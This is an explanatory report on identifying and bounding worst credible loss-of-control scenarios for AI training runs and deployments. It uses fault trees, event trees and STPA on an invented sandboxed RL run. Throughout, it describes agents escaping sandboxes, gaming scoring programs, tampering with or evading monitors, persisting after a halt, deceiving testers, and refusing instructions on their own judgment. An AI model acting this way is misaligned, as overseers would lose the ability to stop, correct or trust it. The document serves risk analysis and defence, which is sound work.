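# Listing and bounding the worst credible loss-of-control scenarios for large AI training runs and deployments

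## What a worst credible loss-of-control scenario is, and who must describe one

A worst credible loss-of-control scenario is the most harmful way people could lose control of a particular AI system, among those that pass a stated test of plausibility. Loss of control means that the system acts outside what its developer or user authorised, and that people cannot promptly correct or stop it. A scenario is a sequence of events that begins from a starting condition, continues through the failure of named barriers, and ends in a stated harm. A barrier is anything that should prevent the sequence or cut it short, such as a network restriction or a monitor. Nuclear engineers have long used a related idea, the maximum credible accident. AI developers adopted the idea more recently, partly because of pressure from European and Californian rules.

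The need to describe a worst credible loss-of-control scenario typically arises when a developer is about to start a large reinforcement-learning (RL) run. In such training, a model attempts tasks many times, and software adjusts it towards whatever behaviour scores well. The worst that could plausibly happen during the run, and how anyone would know, depends on what the model can access and who would notice if it gained further access.

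### Training, internal use and release

In a present-day RL run, the model usually works as an agent, taking a series of actions with tools, such as running code, to complete a task. Each attempt, called an episode, takes place in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what the model can touch. On paper, this is the most confined setting a model will ever occupy. But the model changes during the run, so a test of last week's version is only weak evidence about today's. Training also rewards only the score, so if getting past a barrier raises the score, the model will tend to get better at it. Nobody is waiting for the result of any single episode, and people read only a small sample of the transcripts and leave the rest to software.

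In internal deployment (use of the model by the developer's own staff), the model no longer changes much from day to day, but staff give it access to what they can use themselves, including code repositories, passwords, computing clusters, and perhaps even the code of its monitors. The people watching it are colleagues who want the work done. External deployment spreads the model over the systems of many customers, most of which the developer has never seen. The developer can test the finished model first and filter its inputs and outputs, but the customer will probably have to be the one to notice if something goes wrong deep inside their network. A list of scenarios that fits one of these settings will fit the others badly.

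In an invented example of the training case, a run consists of 5 million episodes of programming and computer-security tasks over 40 days, with up to 10,000 agents working at once. Each agent has its own sandbox, but all the sandboxes connect to the outside only through a shared mirror, from which agents can download public code packages. An automated monitor reads every transcript. Staff read one in 1,000, or 5,000 in total, at a rate of 125 a day. An on-call engineer can halt the whole run within 30 minutes of an alert.

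### When control counts as lost

Definitions of loss of control differ mostly on how severe the outcome must be and whether recovery must be impossible. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared many of them. One of the broadest, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. The *International AI Safety Report*, a consensus document by a large group of experts, uses one of the narrower definitions, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

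The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI falls in between. Its definition, in the copy that appears as Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, covers risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues discuss a coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest option. On a literal reading, the word "reliably" means the Code covers both cases, because neither user could reliably direct the agent. The Safety Report's definition covers neither, because people easily regained control.

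Their own proposal sorts events by degree, along two axes. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more harm and to end the harm it has already set off. A blackout, for example, can continue long after someone has switched off the model that caused it. The mildest degree, Deviation, causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it, though this may take great effort and resources. Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and human extinction is the standard example.

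To place the boundaries, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 with enough detail to put a price on the outcome. Eight of the 12 landed in the Bounded category and four, all of them extinction scenarios, in the Strict one. The prices run from $30 billion to $550 trillion. For the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control they borrowed a figure from a US government risk assessment of 2011, which treats a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reach $1 billion; inflation brings that to about $1.4 billion. They plot a loss of *D* dollars at

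100 × log₁₀(*D*) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

so $1.4 billion sits at 62 on the scale and the cheapest of the 12 scenarios at 71.

The vocabulary is useful, but the measurement is less reliable. As Stix and colleagues acknowledge, they use the same dollar estimate for both axes, so every scenario lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore cannot show the cases that call for two axes, such as a model that copies itself onto thousands of machines and does almost nothing there, or a payment system that crashes disastrously for ten minutes and then recovers. The lower line is also a choice, since the same 2011 assessment has a threshold of only $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure.

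The literature contains no low-cost scenarios, but the inference that low-cost events are therefore not loss of control is even more doubtful. People who write scenarios tend to write about disasters, and keeping only outcomes with an estimated cost will favour the large ones. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Most would probably rank as Deviation on cost alone, but someone planning an RL run needs to know about them. Stix and colleagues partly concede this point when they allow that some contained deviations may be early signs of something worse.

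For planning purposes, the better test of whether control has been lost is whether people can promptly stop the agent. Suppose an agent in the example run escapes its sandbox and the engineer's halt stops it half an hour later. A barrier has failed, and the developer should want to know why, but people have kept control. If the agent has set itself up on someone else's server and keeps running after the halt, people have lost control, regardless of how much damage it does.

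Some writers also count slow losses of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes a range from rapid self-exfiltration, where a model copies itself out of its developer's computers, to gradual disempowerment, where people cede influence to AI systems little by little. Stix and colleagues leave disempowerment out as too uncertain for their method. That omission matters little when analyzing a 40-day training run, but it would matter more for a model that a whole economy uses for years.

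### Where the law draws the line

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, names loss of control without defining it, and relies on a threshold of harm instead. The text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, applies to "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a total that includes any RL. A "catastrophic risk" under the Act is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with such a model will materially contribute to one of two results:

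- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people; or
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model is doing one of the following: "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"; carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; acting without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

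Property includes intangible property, so the loss of valuable data or software counts towards the $1 billion. The words "single incident" are harder to apply. If 100 agents from the example run each break into a different company and do $20 million of damage, the total is $2 billion, but it is unclear under the Act whether that is one incident or 100. An analyst has to settle this before judging whether a scenario meets the threshold, and would be wise to treat agents that escaped by the same route as one incident.

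SB 53 also sets a much lower threshold for reporting. If loss of control of a frontier model kills or injures even one person, it is a "critical safety incident", and the developer must report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

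The EU Code has no comparable number. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain.

### Worst conceivable, worst credible, most likely and expected

People who argue about the worst case often mean different things by it. The example run shows four of these meanings, with figures invented for the arithmetic.

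The worst conceivable outcome of a training run is that the resulting model causes human extinction. Logic alone cannot rule this out, but the same is true of every other large run, and without the intermediate steps the developer cannot tell which barrier to strengthen.

Suppose the worst credible scenario is that agents discover a flaw in the package mirror, escape through it in large numbers, take over machines at several outside firms and keep operating there after the engineer halts the run. Hospitals and payment services that depend on those firms go down for days. The assumed harm is $5 billion, and the assumed probability is 1 in 10,000. Whether this is the worst credible scenario depends on the test for what is credible. An analyst who accepts only steps that some AI system has already carried out may name a much milder scenario, while one who accepts any step that experts cannot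 rule out may name a far worse one, possibly extinction. Two analysts can agree on all the facts and still name different scenarios, so each needs to state the test they used.

The most likely outcome is that agents learn to fool the scoring program and the developer discards a week of training, with no harm to outsiders.

Expected harm is the average of all the outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Add a 1 in 20 chance of a small escape that costs some outside firm $1 million, and the sum is

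0.05 × $1 million + 0.0001 × $5 billion = $50,000 + $500,000 = $550,000.

An average cost of $550,000 may look tolerable to a company that can afford such a run, but none of the possible outcomes costs that amount. Anyone who sees only the average cannot distinguish this run from one that is certain to ruin $550,000 worth of the developer's own hardware, which no regulator would worry about.

The average is also sensitive to error, because about nine-tenths of it comes from the one outcome whose probability nobody has had a chance to observe. If the true probability is 1 in 1,000, expected harm rises to about $5 million. If the analysts never thought of the package mirror, the estimate drops to $50,000, and the run looks safer because they missed a risk.

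The worst case is still not enough by itself. Considered without its probability, it would forbid nearly everything, since someone can always describe a worse one. Averages also work reasonably well for small, frequent, insurable losses, though they work badly when a single loss is too large for the victims to recover from, and when many developers take the same gamble. If the industry did 1,000 independent runs like this one, the chance of at least one $5 billion disaster would be roughly 10%. The EU Code accordingly requires an estimate of both the probability and the severity of harm, but it accepts formats as coarse as a single score of "moderate" or "critical", which can hide the worst case as thoroughly as an average does.

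### The safety case

Once a developer has a worst credible scenario, it needs some way of arguing that the scenario will not happen, or is unlikely enough. The usual form for such an argument in nuclear power and aviation is the safety case. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, define it as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given operational context. It has four parts:

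- A claim about outcomes. In one illustration by Buhl and colleagues, the claim is that a system has less than one chance in 10 million per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more.
- An argument that links the claim to the evidence. For the example run it might be that agents cannot get through the package mirror, and that the monitor would catch any that did before they could settle elsewhere.
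- Evidence, such as the results of attacks that testers made on the mirror, or the share of staged escapes that the monitor noticed.
- A setting in which the argument holds. If the developer gives the agents a web browser on day 12, the argument about the mirror no longer covers every way out.

A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. Buhl and colleagues write mainly about the decision to deploy, but they note that a safety case could also inform the decision to begin a training run. To use one that way, the developer needs the list of scenarios before training starts, because a safety case can address only the dangers someone has written down.

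### Who has to do this work

The EU's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Code of Practice is voluntary, and a company may show by other means that it meets the underlying law. But a company that signs must always treat loss of control as a systemic risk, and Measure 2.2 requires it to develop "appropriate" scenarios for each such risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes this to mean scenarios that illustrate how the risk could materialise in real-world conditions. The developer must then build its risk model on those scenarios, estimate probability and severity, and apply acceptance criteria with a safety margin. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable. Measure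 2.2 lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. It does not require any of them to be the worst credible one, so a signatory could describe only a few moderately severe scenarios and make a fair case that it had complied.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Its heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable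 schedule that it sets. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law. SB 53 does not explicitly require developers to write scenarios, but it is hard to see how they could assess a "foreseeable and material" risk of 50 casualties without describing how those casualties might occur.

Developers turn these rules into procedures in their own frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both regimes, and its definition of loss of control combines the Code's wording with SB 53's language about evading control and committing crimes. The harms it covers include incidents with more than 50 fatalities, whereas SB 53 counts serious injuries as well as deaths. An accident that killed 20 people and badly injured 200 would therefore meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's, although the framework's broader phrase "severe harm" could cover it. OpenAI also sorts models into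 three tiers of loss-of-control capability, which it describes as exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement. In the top tier, a model outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. Such a tier can form part of a scenario, but it does not specify a starting condition, a particular barrier or a harm.

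The three texts treat the stages of a model's life quite differently:

| Stage | EU Code | SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lighter evaluations at trigger points the developer chooses; development may proceed only if the risk is acceptable | Development falls within the definition of catastrophic risk, but a training run triggers no separate assessment | Risk assessment "may" take place during development |
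| Internal use | May proceed only if the risk is acceptable | The framework must cover it; regular summaries go to the state | Covers it "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |
| Release | Full assessment, scenarios included, before the model goes on the market | Public report with summaries of the risk assessments | Evaluations beforehand; no release while the remaining risk is too high |

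Training has the loosest requirements. Under the Code, a developer could finish all 5 million episodes of the example run before the full assessment was due, although another clause forbids it to continue development if the risk is unacceptable. SB 53 does not define internal use, so it is unclear whether an RL run counts. OpenAI has separate guidelines for training runs, but those are company policy. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares California's law with the frontier AI laws passed in New York and Illinois, which also concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

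California may go further. Random Lengths News reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards and require independent safety testing at every stage, including training. The state could also order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency. These are still proposals, and neither SB 53 nor the Code yet requires the developer in the example to show anyone a list of scenarios before the first episode begins.

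## Deriving scenarios from the design of the system

A developer can draw up a first list of scenarios from documents it should already have: the network diagram, the register of accounts and passwords, the monitoring plan and the on-call rota. Engineers in other industries have methods for using such documents to identify sequences of events that end in harm. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten popular techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They advised AI companies to learn from such industries, but warned that the techniques "will certainly not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI. Finding out what the techniques reveal about an AI system requires applying them to one, which a few researchers have since tried.

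Fault trees work backwards from a harm, event trees work forwards from a failure, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how people and software control the system. An analyst has to decide what counts as the system before using any of these methods.

### Setting the boundary

The boundary separates the system, which the developer can change, from its surroundings, which the system might harm. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) studied an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company, and drew the boundary around the whole company, with the internet outside. The same boundary suits a training run, because an analyst who drew it around only the sandbox would leave out the monitor and the engineer, and so miss most of the ways a small failure becomes a large one.

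The run with the package mirror had one obvious way out, so from here on the example is a more tightly closed run, which tests the methods better. For 14 days, a developer runs 2,000 agents at a time on programming and computer-security tasks, for 10 million episodes in all. Each agent has its own sandbox, which is meant to have no internet access. An automated monitor reads the agents' actions in real time and can end any episode. As before, an on-call engineer can halt the whole run within 30 minutes of an alert. An episode therefore lasts about four minutes on average, and about 500 new ones start every minute.

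The analyst then lists everything the agents might be able to affect:

| Kind of thing | In the example run |
|---|---|
| Models | The model in training; the monitor, which is a separate model |
| Tools | A command line and an editor in each sandbox; a scoring service that runs the code agents hand in |
| Credentials | The password with which a sandbox sends work to the scoring service; any password that staff left in a task's files by mistake |
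| Networks | The internal network that joins the sandboxes, the scoring service and the storage; the perimeter between that network and the internet |
| People | The on-call engineer; the staff who write tasks; anyone who reads a transcript |
| Later models | Any model that the developer trains on this run's transcripts, or builds from the model this run produces |

The scoring service is the easiest entry to miss, because it is outside every sandbox and seems like routine infrastructure. Later models belong on the list because a run can do harm after it ends, when the engineer can no longer halt it. If agents learn a trick for fooling the scoring program, and the developer trains its next model on their transcripts, that model may learn the trick too.

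The list covers what the agents could reach, which may be much more than they should. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) similarly includes unintended access points among a system's "affordances", along with the interfaces its designers provide. If an analyst copies a description of the design, such as "no internet access", into the boundary as a fact, the analysis excludes every scenario in which that description is false, and those are the scenarios the developer most needs to hear about.

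The other preliminary is a list of losses. Mylius names six, including stolen intellectual property, lost productivity, legal trouble and damage to reputation, and all six fall on the AI company. Mylius chose them to demonstrate the method and notes that a full study could add other people's losses, such as harm to national security. For a worst credible scenario those additions are essential. In the example run the losses to avoid are:

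- death or injury among people outside the company;
- damage to other organisations' money, data or services;
- a copy of the model running where the developer cannot stop it;
- damage to the developer's own systems, or the loss of the run.

### Working back from the harm

A fault tree starts from the event the developer wants to prevent, which engineers call the top event. Here it is "agents act on outside systems without authorisation". The analyst works out what would have to happen immediately before it, then before that, and stops at failures that someone could check or measure. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur to cause the event above them, while an OR gate joins failures any one of which is enough.

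For the example run, the agents need a route to the outside, and the monitor must fail to end the episode in time. They could get a route in two ways. Either an agent breaks out of its sandbox and the perimeter also lets its traffic through, or an agent hands in code that connects to the internet and the scoring service, which someone has given internet access, runs it. So:

outside action = monitor misses it AND [(sandbox fails AND perimeter fails) OR scoring service has an open connection]

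The monitor can miss something because it misjudges what it reads or because it is not working at all, which adds another OR gate. Multiplying out the brackets gives four minimal sets of failures. Each is enough to cause the top event, and would no longer be enough if any one failure dropped out:

- the sandbox fails, the perimeter fails and the monitor misjudges;
- the sandbox fails, the perimeter fails and the monitor is not working;
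- the scoring service has an open connection and the monitor misjudges;
- the scoring service has an open connection and the monitor is not working.

Short sets deserve attention first. Once somebody has opened the connection, code can leave through the scoring service without the agent ever leaving its sandbox, and the monitor is then the only protection. Somebody might open the connection for an innocent reason, such as a grading script that needs to download a package. The developer might still describe this run as having three layers of protection, which is true for anything that leaves through the sandbox wall but not for code that leaves through the scoring service.

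A minimal set lists only the barriers that fail, so the analyst has to add the starting condition and the resulting harm to complete the scenario.

### Working forward from one failure

An event tree helps the analyst work out what harm could follow from a failure. The analyst picks a single failure, takes the barriers in the order the agent would meet them, and splits the path at each one according to whether it holds.

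Suppose an agent in the example run gets out of its sandbox. If the perimeter holds, the agent stays within the internal network. The fault tree left out this branch because nothing outside has been harmed, but the agent may now be able to reach the scoring service, the storage and the monitor. If the perimeter fails and the monitor ends the episode, the agent has had brief contact with outside systems. If the monitor also misses the escape, the agent acts on those systems. The last split applies the test for lost control, which is whether the engineer's halt stops everything the agent has started.

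Invented probabilities show how the branches combine. Say that the sandbox fails in 1 run in 100, that the perimeter then fails 1 time in 100, and that the monitor then misses the agent 1 time in 10. If these failures are independent, agents act on outside systems by this route in

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00001,

or 1 run in 100,000. It is important to say "run". Had the same figure been a probability per episode, 10 million episodes would produce about 100 such events. (How to get real figures from test data is a separate problem.)

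A simple event tree also treats each barrier as something the agent tests once, whereas an agent that fails can usually try again. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, builds this into the model. Each attempt ends in one of four ways: the agent completes the task within its limits, stops safely, escapes its limits, or carries on to another attempt. In the simplest version the chances are the same every time. If *e* is the chance of escape at each attempt and *r* the chance of carrying on, then the chance of escape within *n* attempts is

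*e* × (1 − *rⁿ*) / (1 − *r*).

If *e* is 1 in 1,000, and an agent has a 20% chance of finishing the task and a 1% chance of giving up at each attempt, then *r* is 78.9% and the chance of escape stays below 0.5% however many attempts the agent has. If the task is impossible to finish within the rules and everything else is the same, *r* rises to 98.9% and the chance of escape after 100 attempts is about 6%. An impossible task is therefore a good starting condition for a scenario, and the example run, with 10 million episodes, will probably contain some impossible tasks by accident.

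Bouke compared the model with 22 real incidents. Six involved tasks that the agent could not complete within its limits. In thirteen, the agent continued when it could have stopped, and the reports on another five did not cover this. In 20 of the 22, the environment allowed the forbidden effect. That figure is weak evidence of how often barriers hold, because an attempt that a barrier stops is much less likely to become an incident. The incidents do support the order of events in the tree, in which the agent persists and the environment then allows the effect. They cannot supply the probabilities, and no published evaluation gave all the figures that Bouke's model needs.

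### When one fault defeats two barriers

The figure of 1 in 100,000 depends on independence, and barriers that share parts are not independent. The sandboxes and the perimeter might both take their network rules from one configuration file, so that a single wrong line opens both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. Suppose that a tenth of sandbox failures are of this kind. The probability becomes

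0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) × 0.1 = 0.000109,

or about 1 in 10,000. Counting the cases in a million such runs makes it easier to see where the increase comes from:

| In 1 million runs | Independent failures | A tenth of sandbox failures also defeat the perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox fails | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| An agent also gets past the perimeter | 100 | 1,090 |
| The monitor ends the episode | 90 | 981 |
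| Agents act on outside systems | 10 | 109 |

Of the 1,090 cases in which an agent gets past the perimeter, 1,000 come from the shared file. A perimeter ten times as reliable would therefore reduce the 109 only to 101, while halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce it to about 60. A developer that assumed the failures were independent might well spend its money on the perimeter instead.

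The monitor may also depend on the same things. If it reads what agents do inside their sandboxes, it could miss an agent that has escaped. Suppose it misses every case that begins with the shared file. Agents then act on outside systems in about 1,009 of the million runs, or 1 in 1,000. That is a hundred times the original estimate, even though each of the three barriers is as reliable as before when tested alone with ordinary faults.

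To look for common causes, the analyst can list what each barrier needs to work, such as software, settings, passwords, electricity and maintenance staff, and check for items that appear more than once. If two barriers depend on the same file, for example, the analyst adds the file to the fault tree as a separate failure. Because that failure disables both barriers, it forms a set of two failures where the old set had three.

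The agents are the largest shared component. All 2,000 are copies of one model, so if one can exploit a weakness, the rest can too. An analyst should therefore hesitate to treat a single escaped agent as the worst case.

### Fault trees for a system that looks for faults

Fault trees and event trees are standard tools of probabilistic risk assessment, which came to prominence in aerospace during the Apollo programme and later became routine in nuclear power. Wisakanto and colleagues think the method needs considerable changes to work for AI. Engineers can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers and measure or model their failure rates, but a neural network does not divide up in that way. An AI system may also find routes to failure that were missing from the diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while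 running. A reinforcement-learning run is uncomfortably close to this, since an estimate that the sandbox has a 1 in 100 chance of failing may be right on day 1 and far too low on day 14.

The method searches for hazards much more broadly, but in less detail. An assessor goes through the system under four headings: its capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its affordances and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, the assessor holds the others fixed and works out what would become possible if that one reached the highest plausible level. The assessor then traces a path from the system to a harm, forwards and backwards, and assigns the result to one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands. The likelihood bands span orders of magnitude because precise figures for unprecedented events would be spurious. A table converts each pair of bands into a risk level from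 0 to 9. In the final report, the assessor gives the highest level in each group of items, so that mild scenarios cannot dilute a severe one.

They also have the assessor consider how both competence and incompetence could cause harm. In the example run, the expected scenario is that a competent agent finds a real flaw in the sandbox. But an incompetent agent on a security exercise could also mistake a real company's address for its practice target and, if the network is open, attack it. A monitor that looks for signs of scheming could miss this because the agent is not trying to escape and appears to be doing its assigned work, so the assumed miss rate of 1 in 10 could be much too low. The fault tree already contains the failures in this scenario, but an analyst who considers only cunning agents would assign them the wrong probabilities.

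The paper cites favourable comments from expert reviewers as evidence that the method finds more than others do. The workbook it describes was an early version that had only begun user testing, and the main text reports no completed assessment of a real system whose results could be compared with another method's. Wisakanto and colleagues say that an assessment takes substantial resources and specialists from several fields, and that the deeper versions may be too slow for urgent decisions. Users can choose a shallower version. The paper also leaves correlated failures across several AI systems to future research, so a developer with 2,000 copies of one model would have to work out how to assess those failures itself.

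### Following the instructions

A barrier can work exactly as its designers intended and still leave people unprotected. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is a method for finding such cases. It treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, whether or not any component has broken. The analyst traces the instructions that people and software give and the information they receive in return.

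**Losses and hazards.** In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside it. In the example run, the hazards that follow from the losses above include agents having a working connection to an outside system, agents being able to alter the monitor, and agents' programs continuing after a halt. Each hazard can be restated as a design rule, so the last one becomes "every program that an agent has started must stop when the engineer halts the run".

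The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who instructs whom. Research managers set deadlines for the training team, which configures the run. The run's software starts and stops the agents. The monitor can end an episode and alert the engineer, and the engineer can halt everything. Scores, transcripts, alerts and network logs go in the other direction. Even a rough drawing will show where feedback is missing. Here, for instance, the engineer can order a halt but receives no independent confirmation that everything has stopped.

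**Unsafe control actions.** The analyst takes each instruction and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

| Instruction | Nobody gives it | Someone gives it when it does harm | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor ends an episode | An agent goes on using an outside connection | The monitor keeps ending harmless episodes, so staff make it less sensitive | The episode ends after the agent has started a program elsewhere | Does not apply |
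| The engineer halts the run | Agents stay active on outside systems | A halt over a false alarm leads managers to demand approval for the next one | The halt takes 30 minutes, during which 15,000 new episodes start | Staff restart the run before anyone has found the way out |

**Causal scenarios.** The analyst then looks for reasons why each unsafe action might happen, such as the engineer halting the run too late. Suppose that on day 9 the monitor flags a connection to an outside address. The engineer has had dozens of false alarms that week and believes the sandboxes have no internet access, so they assume this alert is false too and leave it until morning. The monitor and the halt button both work, but the engineer's mental picture of the system, which STPA calls the process model, is wrong because it came from the design documents.

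None of the four minimal sets matches this scenario, because they all require the monitor to miss the agent, and here the monitor raised the alarm. An analyst could add "engineer disbelieves alert" to the fault tree, but would have to think of it first. With STPA, the analyst finds it by working through the table.

### What STPA has turned up so far

Mylius tried these steps on a scenario in which the internal research agent might send confidential code out of the company. Mylius identified 18 hazards and analysed one in detail, using four unsafe control actions chosen as a cross-section. Some of the causes were organisational. Staff who notice an incident may delay a shutdown because a project is urgent, or may lack the authority to insist on one. Other causes were human, such as the AI system persuading a reviewer to approve its work, or technical, such as a bug that stops a command from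 taking effect, with no check to reveal the failure.

Mylius compared the STPA results with an earlier outline of a safety case for the same scenario, and reports that STPA found causes the outline should address. This is plausible, because a technical argument about a monitor can easily leave out who has the power to stop work. But the outline was never meant to be exhaustive, and no second team applied a different method to the same scenario. Mylius also accepts that another systematic technique might have found the same causes. The study therefore gives good reason to work systematically, but weaker reason to use STPA in particular.

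The amount of work STPA requires is also uncertain. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose early repair would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Google was studying the reliability of its services, so the pilot may not show how much work it takes to analyse an AI system that could work against its controls. Five months is also a long time to prepare for a 14-day run. However, much of the control structure will carry over from one run to the next, and an analyst can save time by following up only the unsafe actions that lead to the worst losses. Mylius suggests that language models could do some of the work, since STPA divides it into small steps, but cites research that describes such use as experimental. Another difficulty is that, for a training run, the model assisting the analyst might be closely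 related to the model under study.

To help other analysts with the final step, identifying causes, Barrett and colleagues examined each part of the simplest control loop, in which people are in charge of a system that contains an AI. The parts are the people's rules for acting, their understanding of the system, the channels for commands and feedback, and the AI itself. This produced a table of prompts. Some describe a deceptive AI that behaves well during tests. Others concern the people in charge, who may depend on the system too heavily to switch it off, or may relax a precaution after a period without incidents that was due more to luck than to safety. Another describes an AI that refuses an instruction because it understands the designers' aims better than the person who gave the instruction. An analyst who listed only hostile behaviour would miss this case, even though people would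 have lost the ability to direct the system.

Barrett and colleagues tested the table on an imaginary AI agent that reads intercepted chats for an intelligence agency and flags bomb plots. They found it straightforward to use, and many of its rows applied, but they had written the table themselves, so this shows little about how well it would work for anyone else. They did not compare it with other methods or give a figure for the cost, and they say that no technique is guaranteed to find every hazard. The table covers only systems in operation, and excludes training, several agents together, and an AI that modifies its own training process. It therefore does not cover the example run, which involves both training and several agents. If an agent tampered with the scoring program, the run would also involve an AI modifying its own training process.

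### When the model can redraw the diagram

These methods all rely on a diagram drawn beforehand, and a capable agent may be able to change the system it describes. A fault tree contains only the components that analysts knew about when they drew it. If agents discover that they can leave messages for one another in shared storage, they gain a channel that no gate in the tree represents. An event tree also fixes the order of events, so a tree that places the perimeter before the monitor omits the case where an agent disables the monitor first.

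STPA handles confusion among people better, but the arrows in its diagrams, which show what controls what, need a fixed direction. The monitor controls the agents only as long as they cannot edit its settings. If they can, control runs both ways, and the engineer may see only the alerts that the agents have allowed through. Likewise, an agent that learns to give instructions to other agents becomes a controller that no manager appointed.

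One partial remedy is to draw the diagram twice. The first version shows the run as its designers intend it. In the second, the analyst adds an arrow from the agents to everything on the boundary list that they could alter, then goes through the four kinds of unsafe action again, treating the agents as the ones giving instructions. In the example run, this should reveal ways the agents could tamper with the monitor, the scoring service and the training data for later models. It will not help with a component that is missing from the list. Barrett and colleagues raise the possibility that no effective control structure exists for some very advanced system. They argue that trying to draw one could still be useful, because it might convince the designers not to build the system.

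The diagrams also go out of date. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for risk analysis to continue throughout development. In a training run, that means revising the boundary list and the minimal sets whenever the agents get a new tool.

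## Deriving scenarios from narratives, exercises and expert panels

The diagrams for the example run cover only the developer's company. The fault trees leave out a rival that releases a better model that week, or a hosting firm that doesn't answer its phone at night. An STPA diagram includes managers, but not the quarrels and deadlines that affect how long they take to act. Any of these could turn a half-hour incident into one that lasts for days. To include such factors, researchers write stories about the future, have people act out a crisis, or ask a panel of experts. They then have to work out how much of the result to believe.

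### Starting from the worst outcome

In 2025 a team at RAND, an American policy research organisation, started from the worst outcome, human extinction, and looked for ways that AI could cause it. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too numerous, adaptable and scattered. A single such scenario would refute the hypothesis. The team considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether one would try.

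They examined three means of killing. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusions of their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*:

| Means | Main obstacle | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000 or so warheads are too few to hit everyone or to irradiate all farmland | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction |
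| Engineered pathogens | Some communities would isolate themselves, and a few thousand survivors could revive the species | The team could not say whether extinction was likely, but "cannot rule out the possibility" |
| Heating the planet with industrial gases | An AI would have to hide the manufacture of a few hundred megatons | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear what part AI would play |

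The team also named four things that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing; and
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

They concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. This list is probably more useful to a developer than the three scenarios, because testers can't test whether a model would cause extinction, but they can find out whether it deceives them or can keep a server running unaided.

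The conclusions depend heavily on the team's choice of extinction as the threshold. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would not meet it alone, because more than 800,000 would survive, but it would still belong on a list of the worst credible scenarios. The team also acknowledged that combining the means changes the answer, since a less deadly pathogen might be enough if nuclear weapons struck the places where people survived. Nuclear war could therefore contribute to extinction as a second step, even though it is ruled out as the sole cause.

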